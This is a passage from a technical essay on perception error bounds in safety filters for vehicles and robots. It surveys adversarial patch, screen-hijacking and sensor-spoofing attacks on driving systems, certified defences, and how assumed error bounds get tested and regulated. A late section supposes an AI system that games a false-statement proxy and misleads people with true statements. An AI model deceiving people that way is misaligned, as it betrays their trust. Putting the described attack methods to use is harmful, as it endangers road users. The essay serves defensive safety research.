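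A short attack can succeed if it comes at the right moment. If the vehicle has stopped at 3 m, eight distance estimates that are each 3 m too long make it cross the 2 m line. The same eight estimates at 10 m would do no harm, since the vehicle would still be about 6.6 m away when they ended. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, lists conditions under which removing an object from LiDAR data leads to a collision: the attack is nearly continuous, the object is close, and the system prioritizes the LiDAR over its other sensors. For this reason, *RACF* (2026) compares the duration of an attack with the system's reaction time and counts late braking as a failure.

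Benchmarks have begun to include attack timing as well. *ATLAS* (2026) adds simulated LiDAR attacks to recorded drives and varies when they begin and how they build up. Its phantom objects either stay in one place on the road or move with the car.

### What happens to the vehicle

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the running example. The researchers connected OpenPilot, a driver assistance system with more than 10,000 users, to a driving simulator. A car travelling at 50 mph approached a slower one, and once the gap fell below 80 m, they altered the network's estimate of the gap. The errors included 10, 15 and 38 m, based on what printed or projected patches had achieved in earlier work. The study therefore tests what happens after the error exceeds a bound, but not how easily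 a patch can cause that.

Emergency braking is a natural backup, but its value depends on where its data come from. Under the study's rules, a car travelling at 50 mph behind one at 30 mph should start emergency braking about 53 m away. If the emergency brake uses the same distance estimate as the cruise control, and that estimate is 38 m too long, braking starts at about 15 m. Chen and colleagues conclude that independent sensors for emergency braking are critical. They also found that, even without an attack, OpenPilot often failed to detect the car ahead at close range and sometimes braked very late, so a bound based on its ordinary behaviour would already have been hard to justify.

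Independent sensors help only if the controller uses them well. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a simulated route of 1,130 m. The attacks disturbed only the camera images, with blur, coloured stripes or false objects, and left LiDAR, radar and the other sensors untouched. The driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other offences, fell by up to 99%. Some tests attacked only every fourth time step, or every eleventh, which affects about 9% of images. The paper found that intermittent attacks were enough to cause catastrophic failures.

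Patches can also cause long runs of errors. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, placed patches on a simulated bus shelter and a billboard. Three vision-language driving models recommended the attacker's chosen unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without a patch. The failures lasted 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average, or roughly 3 to 4 s at the study's sampling rate of one frame every half second. A car travelling at 30 km/h, the speed in the bus shelter test, covers at least 25 m in that time.

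In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (June 2026) tested a patch on the back of other vehicles against four planners. Each planner scores a fixed list of possible trajectories and chooses the best. The table gives the share of scenarios with an unsafe time to collision (the planned path leaves too little time before an impact) and the share with a collision. The random patch shows how much of the effect comes from covering part of a vehicle with any pattern.

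| Planner | Unsafe time to collision: no patch / random / attack | Collisions: no patch / random / attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 4.9% / 7.1% / 22.8% | 1.3% / 2.2% / 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.5% / 9.3% / 10.9% | 9.3% / 9.2% / 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.7% / 2.6% / 8.5% | 2.6% / 2.6% / 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.8% / 1.0% / 2.6% | 0.7% / 0.7% / 2.9% |

One patch had to work in every scene, and its effect varied widely between planners. Bouzidi and colleagues inserted the patch into recorded images and never printed it, although they call the attack physical. The benchmark also scores a planned trajectory against a recording, so later images don't respond to what the car does. The patch covered half of the target vehicle's outline, and the attacker knew the planner's internal weights. When the attack instead made small changes to every pixel of the front camera image, collision rates reached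 26% to 51%.

None of these planners has a stated error bound. They turn images into trajectories or actions without a distance estimate proven to be within ε of the true distance, and Bouzidi and colleagues point out that no safety filter checks the chosen trajectory. The results show how much control an attacker can gain through a camera, but they don't refute any safety proof.

### An attack that breaks no safety rule

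In February 2026, *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) first described an attack that a safety filter might not react to at all. The attacker drives ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the car, watches how the victim responds, and changes the picture to steer the victim along a different route. In simulation, the victim reached the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes with each of the two driving systems tested. Again, neither system has a stated error bound. Success fell from 25 of 26 attempts on routes with one intersection to 20 of 26 on routes with three.

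The hijacked car drove much like a normal one. It ran no red lights and braked hard less often than on the same routes without an attack, though it failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs. A CBF that keeps the car in a lane and away from obstacles would seldom have needed to intervene. The error was small, lasted minutes rather than seconds, and led the car towards another safe state. To exclude this attack, the specification would have to include the destination, and the car would need a source of position data that the attacker cannot influence.

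Heavy rain sometimes defeated the attack by blurring the screen. A defence that processes the image to weaken patches reduced successful attempts from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. With so few attempts, this drop could be due to chance.

### GUARDIAN: a bound computed for each image

The defence that fits most directly into the proofs described so far is by Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*. Its attacker may know the network completely and change every pixel, but by no more than a fixed amount ρ. At each time step, the method goes through four steps:

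1. Take the received image and consider every image that differs from it by at most ρ in each pixel. The unaltered image is one of them.
2. Use a neural network verifier to enclose the network's estimates for all these images in a range from l to r.
3. Widen the range by the ordinary error bound ε, because the network can be wrong even on an unaltered image. The true state lies between l − ε and r + ε.
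4. Keep the proposed action if it is safe for every state in that range. Otherwise choose the action with the best worst case.

Suppose the camera in the running example reads 10 m and the verifier finds that the estimate for the unaltered image could be from 8 to 11.5 m. With ε = 1 m, the true distance is between 7 and 12.5 m, and the speed limit is 0.5(7 − 2), or 2.5 m/s, compared with 3.5 m/s without an attacker. If small changes to an image barely affect the network's output, the range is narrow and the vehicle loses little speed. Engineers therefore don't have to allow for the worst attack on any image when they choose ε.

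The fourth step uses a value function V, which corresponds to Jahanshahi and Chen's barrier-value function and is non-negative at states that can be kept safe. An action passes if V stays non-negative after the next step for every state in the range.

Sometimes no action passes, because the range includes states that are already unsafe. Most of the earlier filters then have no solution or protect only a larger set. GUARDIAN relies on the machine having been safe so far, which means the true state must be one of the safe ones. If pushing the control in one direction improves V at every possible state near the boundary, the filter pushes as far as it can in that direction. For the true state, this is at least as good as the safe action known to exist.

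Rober and colleagues tested the filter on the TaxiNet runway problem, in which the aircraft has to stay within 10 m of the centre line. With ρ = 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white, an attack drove the unfiltered aircraft off the runway, but the filtered one stayed on. Between 233 and 236 m along the runway, the range of possible states extended past the edge, and the filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn. Each step took 0.032 s on a desktop processor, well within the 0.1 s control cycle.

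They also sampled 100,000 possible true paths compatible with the received images, and all of them stayed on the runway. These paths share the same images and actions, so the samples test only one attack, though thoroughly.

The proof needs more than the limit on pixel changes:

- ε must hold for every unaltered image, so someone still has to establish it by one of the earlier methods.
- The control action is a single number, such as a steering angle.
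- Near the boundary of the safe set, one direction of control must be suitable for all the possible states. Engineers can check this in advance. It fails for a robot that doesn't know which side of a pillar it is on.
- The attack and the ordinary error must be small enough that the possible states stay within the region where such a direction exists. This has to be checked during operation.

V also needs a grid of states, as the barrier-value function does. The runway images have only 128 pixels. Verifying a network that takes the larger images from a modern camera would take much longer and probably give wider ranges.

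### Why a limit per pixel does not cover a patch

A limit of 0.021 allows each pixel to change by about 5 of the 255 steps between black and white. This covers an attacker who adds a faint pattern to the whole image, usually by tampering with the camera feed. A printed patch leaves most pixels unchanged but can turn a few from black to white, a change almost 50 times the limit.

Raising ρ to 1 would cover the patch, but it would also allow every other image. The verifier would have to return every output the network can produce, and the vehicle would stop.

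A patch is better described as a small region that may contain anything, while the rest of the image is unchanged. In principle, the verifier could check every possible position of that region. In an 8×16 image, a patch of 2×2 pixels has 105 possible positions. If checking each one took as long as a GUARDIAN step, one image would take more than 3 s.

Certified patch defences use this attacker model. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) lets the attacker fill any region from a stated list with anything, and gives a lower bound on the quality of the network's output. *CertMask* (2025) masks parts of the image so that at least one mask covers the whole patch, wherever it is. Both guarantees hold even if the attacker knows the defence. But engineers must know the patch's maximum size, and *CertMask* leaves unknown sizes to future work.

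Other methods guarantee only an alarm. The method in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is guaranteed to detect every harmful patched version of a certified image, but the guarantee doesn't cover images that fail the conditions for certification. Certification of this kind usually needs the correct label, which is available in a test set but not on the road. A high certified rate in testing therefore describes only the test images, and an attacker may wait for a scene in which the guarantee doesn't apply.

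These defences protect labels rather than distances. A system could adapt the masks by estimating the distance once with each mask in place and driving according to the shortest estimate. At least one estimate would be free of the attacker's influence, so the vehicle would be safe if ε also bounded the error on masked images. But when the patch covers half of the vehicle ahead, as in the study by Bouzidi and colleagues, the mask that hides the patch also hides much of the vehicle, so the bound for masked images would have to be very wide.

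### Conformal prediction against an attacker

Robust conformal prediction combines calibration data with a limit on the attack. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses a neural network verifier to compute how far a permitted change could move the result, and enlarges the conformal set by that amount. The method works for numerical estimates as well as labels. In the running example, if the verified range is 8 to 11.5 m and the 95% conformal bound is 0.8 m, the set runs from 7.2 to 12.3 m. This is GUARDIAN's calculation with a conformal bound in place of the worst-case ε.

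The 95% still refers to the unaltered image, which must be exchangeable with the calibration images. That assumption is reasonable for a single photograph, because the attacker alters the image after it is sampled. In a control loop, an attack on one image also changes where the vehicle goes, so later images may come from places that no calibration run reached. The same can happen after a change of filter.

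The method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) adds random noise to the input, and its coverage is an average over that noise. If the noise is fixed, an attacker who can exploit it can break the coverage, so the random numbers must stay secret. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) also describes how to calculate how far the coverage of ordinary conformal sets could fall under an attack of a given strength, which helps in deciding whether an existing system needs a defence.

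### Filters for partly compromised sensors

Another approach limits the number of sensors the attacker controls instead of the size of the error. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong et al., 2025) assumes an attacker who knows the true state, the dynamics and the defence, and who can replace the readings of at most s of the p sensors with any values. The set of sensors under attack stays the same over time.

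The filter leaves out each possible combination of s sensors in turn and reconstructs the state from the rest. It discards a reconstruction if the recent readings used for it don't fit the machine's dynamics. At least one reconstruction uses only uncompromised sensors, so the true state is always among the remaining candidates. The filter then looks for an action that is safe for all of them.

An attacker might control one of the two sensors from the earlier example, a camera accurate to 1 m and a radar accurate to 0.3 m. If the camera reads 13 m and the radar reads 10 m, the true distance is either 12 to 14 m or 9.7 to 10.3 m. The vehicle therefore drives as if the distance were 9.7 m, at up to 3.85 m/s, and doesn't need to identify the compromised sensor. The attacker can still stop the vehicle by making that sensor report a very short distance.

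The strength of the guarantee depends on the number of spare sensors. If the state can be recovered after removing any s sensors, the machine is safe as long as the filter always finds an action, but whether it will is hard to check in advance. If the state can be recovered after removing any 2s sensors, only the true state fits the data, because any p − s sensors include at least p − 2s unattacked ones, which are enough to determine the state. In the idealised case without noise, an action then always exists. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) gives conditions under which machines with linear dynamics are safe with fewer spare sensors.

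Tan and colleagues simulated a wheeled vehicle that had to stay within 3 units of a line. The attacker controlled two of its five sensors and fed them the readings of an imaginary vehicle that obeyed the same dynamics, so a check for sudden jumps would not have detected the attack. The real vehicle stayed within the permitted band with the filter, but left it without the filter while the remote controller received readings that looked like a normal drive.

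*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to noisy sensors and tested it on a real drone that had to stay within 3 m of the origin in each horizontal direction. The researchers altered one of eight measurements in software. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the permitted area when they froze the reading at 2.5 m, scaled it to a quarter or shifted it by 1.5 m. With the secure filter, it returned to the area and resumed its route, though more cautiously under the shift. When the filter finds no action, the drone receives a command to stop moving.

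The theorem for noisy sensors requires a known limit on the error of every uncompromised sensor, so it doesn't remove the need for ε. The hardware test didn't examine how uncompromised sensors disagree, because the second set of readings was a copy of the first. The guarantee covers one altered measurement, but spoofing a single GPS receiver changes both horizontal coordinates.

*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) replaces the fixed limit s with a probability that each sensor is compromised. The method updates these probabilities from the alerts of an existing anomaly detector and switches off suspicious sensors. If the probabilities are inconclusive, it makes a small test movement chosen so that genuine and false readings should differ. This can keep estimates accurate with fewer assumptions about the number of attacked sensors,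 but it depends on the detector raising alerts.

Counting sensors works best when the attacker has to compromise each one separately. A patch on the back of a lorry may make three cameras that use the same network misjudge the distance in the same way. For this attack they count as one sensor, and a majority vote among them would accept the wrong distance. A radar doesn't respond to printed colours, so adding one gives more protection than adding a fourth camera.

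## Judging whether the bound is a supported assumption

Spare sensors and certified patch defences limit what an attacker can do, but their guarantees still start from a bound on the error of the uncompromised sensors. Critics argue that assuming such a bound only moves the problem. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* told the proponents of guaranteed-safe AI that "you've just moved it around a bit". Applied to cameras, the charge has four steps:

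1. The proof needs an error bound that holds in every environment in the operating design domain.
2. Nobody can formally describe the images that those environments produce.
3. Engineers can therefore only sample the errors.
4. The safety claim is therefore empirical, although it looks like a theorem.

### Does the argument go through?

A worst-case proof needs a bound that holds in every environment. A conformal bound requires less because it allows some errors to exceed it, but conditions such as fog must be about as common in service as they were during calibration. Engineers who switch to a probabilistic bound therefore still need to know how often different environments occur.

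The domain also usually lacks a formal description. Hsieh and colleagues wrote in 2021 that "it does not make sense to prove anything mathematically" about the function that turns states into images, because engineers may not know all the conditions that affect it. There are exceptions. In a simulator, the two lighting numbers that Li and colleagues use for their Lyapunov perception contracts describe a domain exactly, because the software fixes everything else in the picture. The flat road sign studied by Santa Cruz and colleagues is another exception.

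For an ordinary street, engineers have to sample, so the safety claim is empirical. Every claim about a physical machine is partly empirical, which makes this objection weaker than it sounds. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Eliminating the software risk would reduce a 50% failure rate to about 40%, a worthwhile improvement that still falls far short of guaranteeing a landing.

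The people who run guaranteed-safe AI research largely accept that verification moves the difficulty to the specifications and assumptions. Nora Ammann directs the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), she writes that as verification scales up, the trust base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need to audit these carefully. The disagreement is about whether an error bound is easier to audit than the safety claim it replaces.

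### What the proof changes about testing

An error bound is easier to state than an assumption about images. A 640×480 colour image contains 921,600 values, whereas the bound in the running example concerns only two, the true distance and the estimate. Someone could refute the bound by measuring the distance with a tape measure and comparing it with the estimate.

Assuming a bound on perception error simplifies what engineers measure, but it doesn't shrink the set of environments. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%, whether a failure means "the error exceeded 1 m" or "the vehicle hit the obstacle". Counting collisions can give the better number, as it did in the corridor test by Yang and colleagues. Engineers who only want the collision rate of one car on one route can count collisions and skip the proof.

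The proof is useful when conditions in service differ from the tests in a way the theorem covers. Suppose the recorded overestimates never exceeded 1 m, but they came in short bursts. If the 1 m bound is right, the theorem also covers an overestimate that lasts a whole minute, from any safe starting distance, although no test run contained one. It also covers a different cruise control behind the same filter, whereas a collision count from the old cruise control is weak evidence about the new one. Both conclusions depend on the bound, which may no longer hold when the new controller takes the vehicle to unfamiliar places.

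Engineers can also use the proof to decide where to test. In the running example, the contract allows a reading of at most 3 m when the vehicle is 2 m from the obstacle, but 23 m when it is 3 m away, so the last metre matters most. If only 2% of ordinary images come from that metre, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 60 of them. Even if none of those 60 violates the contract, engineers can only bound the violation rate there at about 5%. With 3,000 images from the last metre and no violations, they could bound it at 0.1%. Without analysing the closed loop, they would have little reason to concentrate their labelled images there.

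The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. Deriving a contract is threat modelling for only one threat, a wrong estimate. It doesn't reveal that the lens may get dirty, so it can't replace broader threat modelling.

### Is a friction coefficient any different?

Other engineering proofs rest on measured constants too. A proof that a car stops in time assumes a friction coefficient μ between the tyres and the road. From speed v, the braking distance is

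v²/(2μg)

where g is 9.81 m/s². Nobody has a formal description of all roads, so μ also comes from samples, and the assumption can fail badly. At 10 m/s, a car needs about 7 m to stop on dry asphalt with μ = 0.7, and about 51 m on ice with μ = 0.1. Black ice is to the brakes roughly what fog is to the camera.

People disagree about how reassuring this is. In the comment thread under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper, argued that each branch of engineering has formal models and safe design rules, which extensive experiments ground in physics. Another commenter replied that the approximations behind such models are local to each application, and that engineers mostly rely on data from the level at which they work and overbuild to dampen the effects they can't model. Dickson similarly argues that structural engineers'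 models of bridges produce estimates of failure rather than guarantees. If so, the comparison with friction supports using a measured ε as an input to an estimate rather than a guarantee.

Adding a safety margin works less well for perception error than for tyre friction. A designer who doubts that μ is 0.7 can plan for 0.35, which doubles the braking distance, and experience with water, temperature and rubber indicates how low μ is likely to go and on which roads. If the doubt is about whether ε is 1 m, the designer can plan for 2 m, but a network that misses the obstacle may report 50 m, and no theory predicts the conditions in which this will happen. Retraining the network also invalidates its measured error, whereas a software update doesn't change a tyre's μ.

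Dalrymple and colleagues note that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They mention a rigorous theory of how deep networks generalise as one possible way to extrapolate from tests to new conditions. Such a theory would make perception more reliable, as mechanics did for bridges, but engineers do not have one yet.

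The perception error bound ε and the friction coefficient therefore have the same logical role, but engineers know more about why friction varies than about why perception error does. For a flat sign of known shape, geometry explains most of the variation in error, so the bound is almost as well supported as a friction coefficient. For pedestrians on a city street, nobody has a complete list of what affects the error, so ε is mainly a summary of past tests.

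### Where the method cannot start

So far, someone could always measure the true state another way. The method requires a quantity with a definite value, an instrument that doesn't share the perception system's errors, and a model of how actions change the quantity. Distance meets all three requirements, but whether a person is being deceived may meet none of them.

Suppose a developer wants to bound the error of a deception detector and uses human judges to label the data. If the judges recognise 70 of every 100 deceptions, a detector that copies them exactly has a measured error of zero but misses the other 30. When a system measures distance, engineers can add the label's own error η to the bound because they know the tape measure's accuracy from elsewhere. The developer has no such independent estimate of the judges' error. Worse, the judges are most likely to mislabel deceptions that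 succeed, which are the ones the detector is meant to catch.

Experiments can create a ground truth. A researcher who instructs a system to lie about a playing card knows which of its statements are lies. But a bound calibrated on these lies applies to new ones only if the two sets are exchangeable, and a system that deceives people for some other purpose may lie quite differently.

For some concepts, a better instrument would not help because there is no agreed value to compare an estimate with. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, for example, because people disagree in borderline cases about whether somebody has been harmed. Developers can switch to a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the number of false statements in a conversation, and bound the error in that count. This bound doesn't cover the gap between false statements and harm. Dalrymple and colleagues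 warn that a proxy may match people's judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimises for the proxy. An AI system trained to keep the count low could still mislead people with true statements, just as, in Dickson's example, real photographs can mislead when somebody presents them out of context.

Even with perfect labels, a model of the person would still be missing. The running example has a formula for how speed changes distance, but nobody has a formula for how the next sentence changes what a person believes. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), which Ammann also wrote, asked how anyone could produce "a sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a model that includes everything a person might do while still ruling something out. Ammann had already conceded much of this in the post, describing the approach as a poor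 fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and a better fit for electrical grids and supply chains. Power can be metered and stock can be counted, so a perception bound there at least refers to something measurable.

### Sensors in guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0, where the assumptions are implicit in the training data, to Level 5, where developers need no model because they prove that the specification holds in every possible world. They suggest that developers might treat sensors at Level 5, but that social phenomena would not allow such rigour.

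It seems possible in principle to prove that a camera's chip passes on every pixel value unaltered, whatever the camera is pointed at. But an error bound on distance can't hold in every possible world. A camera facing an empty road could record the same image as one facing a life-size photograph of that road on a wall 5 m ahead. The network would give the same answer in both cases, and that answer can't be within 1 m of the free distance in both. The bound therefore needs an assumption about the environment that rules out some possible worlds.

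The paper also discusses sensors that provably reveal tampering and erase their secret keys when it happens. These would show that an image came from the camera, but they would not protect against a printed patch on a lorry, because the camera records the patch correctly and the error arises in the network.

For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to learn parts of the world model from data. Monitors would check during operation whether the assumed domain still holds and switch to a backup if it doesn't. Ammann relies on monitors in a similar way in a 2025 post, which describes a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. The robot was trained in a simulation that uses three extra springs to represent the contact between the ball and the soft rubber. This approximation has no certified error bound, but a monitor could compare its predictions with what happens and switch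 to a backup controller if the two diverge.

Monitoring is useful even with a conditional guarantee, because a monitor can test the condition. A commenter on the post overlooked this in calling monitoring an excellent idea that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". However, a monitor is better at checking the model of the ball than the bound on the camera, because it gets its observations through the same camera. In the table-tennis example, if the springs are wrong, the next few images show the ball somewhere unexpected. But if the camera places every ball 5 cm too far to the left, predictions and observations can agree perfectly while the robot misses.

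ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the web page of the £59 million programme, reports a change of direction that postpones much of this problem. ARIA dropped a planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and moved the focus to cybersecurity, although existing projects will run to completion. It attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any difficulty with sensing. The change still shifts work towards problems with little or no perception, because a program's state consists of values in memory that a verifier can represent exactly. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices among the later targets, whose measurements will need error bounds.

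### The evidence that aviation would need

A 95% guarantee per run falls far short of aviation standards. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, put the usual requirement for life-critical systems at a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for missions of 1 to 10 hours. They calculate that a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per 10-hour mission would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years.

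Conformal prediction leads to the same number, because a finite bound with a miss probability of 10⁻⁹ needs almost a billion calibration runs, or about 10¹⁰ hours at 10 hours per run. The next table shows how much failure-free testing would give 95% confidence in different failure rates, assuming independent 10-hour runs.

| Permitted failure rate per run | Runs without a failure | Time for one vehicle |
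|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 25 days |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 3.4 years |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | 342 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion | 3.4 million years |

A fleet of 10,000 vehicles could gather enough evidence to support the bound in the third row in under two weeks, but would need 342 years for the last row. The bound in the second row may be enough for a slow warehouse robot.

The comparison slightly overstates the risk of a 95% bound, because the other 5% are runs with an oversized error, and most oversized errors do no harm. But engineers can't expect such runs to be much rarer than 5%. According to *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, average coverage exceeds its target by at most 1/(M + 1) for M calibration runs, provided the scores have a continuous distribution.

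A controller that tolerates a few bad estimates could close the gap if errors were independent, but real errors persist because the glare that spoils one image usually spoils the next. Butler and Finelli convert the mission requirement into a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, assuming ten inputs a second. If it took three oversized errors in a row to cause an accident and errors were independent, each could have a probability of about 1 in 71,000. Some 213,000 independent images without an oversized error would support that figure. But if half of all oversized errors are followed by two more, the permitted probability of an oversized error drops to about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, only twice the original requirement.

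Redundant sensors raise the same question. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components each fail at a rate of 1/n, and independently, both fail together at a rate of 1/n². A camera and a radar could therefore meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per mission if each failed in one mission out of 31,600. About 95,000 failure-free missions would support each sensor's rate, and 10,000 vehicles could complete them in four days. But if very heavy rain makes both sensors fail in one mission out of a million, the pair fails a thousand times too often, and the 95,000 missions have a 91% chance of containing no such rain. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to running several separately written programs side by side. They argue that experiments can't establish independence at these failure rates, and that independence isn't obvious enough to take as an axiom.

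Fixing failures as they appear doesn't avoid the testing either. Butler and Finelli use data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. Extrapolating the trend, they estimate that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and that the last of the 23 bugs would take about 340,000 years to find. Retraining a network after each failure is similar, but the new version may also fail on images that the old one handled correctly.

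Computing has become much cheaper since 1993. A million simulators running continuously would complete 10¹⁰ hours in about 14 months. This could reveal many rare failures, but the measured failure rate would apply to simulated images, and engineers would still have to show that real images cause no additional failures.

### What the standards ask for

Aviation authorities approve conventional flight software without requiring 10¹⁰ hours of testing. Under DO-178C, the usual standard, developers write requirements, trace each one to code and tests, and check how much of the code the tests exercise. The standard doesn't assign the software a failure probability. This method needs requirements to trace, and for a camera network the tracing stops at the images. A perception contract could extend it a little further by giving the network a requirement in metres for each true state, but tests would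 still check that requirement on only a sample of cases.

Regulators and standards bodies have been adapting their methods to machine learning. EASA, the European aviation regulator, asks developers in the second issue of its concept paper (2024) to define the operating domain and show that their data are complete and representative. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint effort in 2019 to produce one for machine learning. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as a wrong distance estimate from a working camera in glare. ISO/PAS 8800 added guidance on AI in road vehicles in 2024.

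"Complete and representative" is the relocated problem in a regulator's words. To judge whether data represent a domain, an assessor has to know what can vary in it, and a long list of recorded conditions doesn't show that the list is complete. The developer usually answers with a safety case, a structured argument that links the claim to its evidence. A proof can be one part of such an argument, with the error bound as a separate claim that needs its own support. The support an assessor should look for depends on the kind of bound:

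| Kind of bound | What the developer assumes | What evidence supports it | How its failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed worst-case limit | No error in the domain ever exceeds ε | Test errors well below ε, and a reason why larger ones cannot occur | One labelled image with a larger error, or a second sensor that disagrees by more than both bounds allow |
| Limit inferred from nearby samples | The error changes gradually, at no more than a known rate | Dense samples in every variable that affects the image, and a derivation of the rate | Very different errors in neighbouring states, often where something blocks the view |
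| Limit proved from a sensor model | The camera produces only images that the model allows | Camera calibration, measurements of the scene, and real images compared with rendered ones | A real image outside the permitted difference, or an estimate outside the computed range |
| Violation rate for a contract or limit fixed in advance | The trials are independent and come from the conditions of use | Enough labelled trials for the claimed rate, separate from the data used for fitting | More violations than claimed in fresh labelled trials |
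| Conformal bound for a whole run | The new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs | Complete runs with the same controller and software, in the weather and places of use | Too many misses in fresh labelled runs; unfamiliar images may give an earlier warning |
| Long-run average that adapts | The system learns the true error soon after each estimate | A second sensor that supplies the true state | A cluster of misses while the average stays on target |
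| Bound under attack | The attacker stays within a stated limit on pixels or sensors | Protected data links, physically different sensors, and an ordinary bound for unaltered images | Possibly no visible sign, because false readings can look normal |
| Agreement with human labels | The judges' labels match the true state | Cases in which the truth is known by construction | Perhaps only in later harm, because the judges can make the same mistake |
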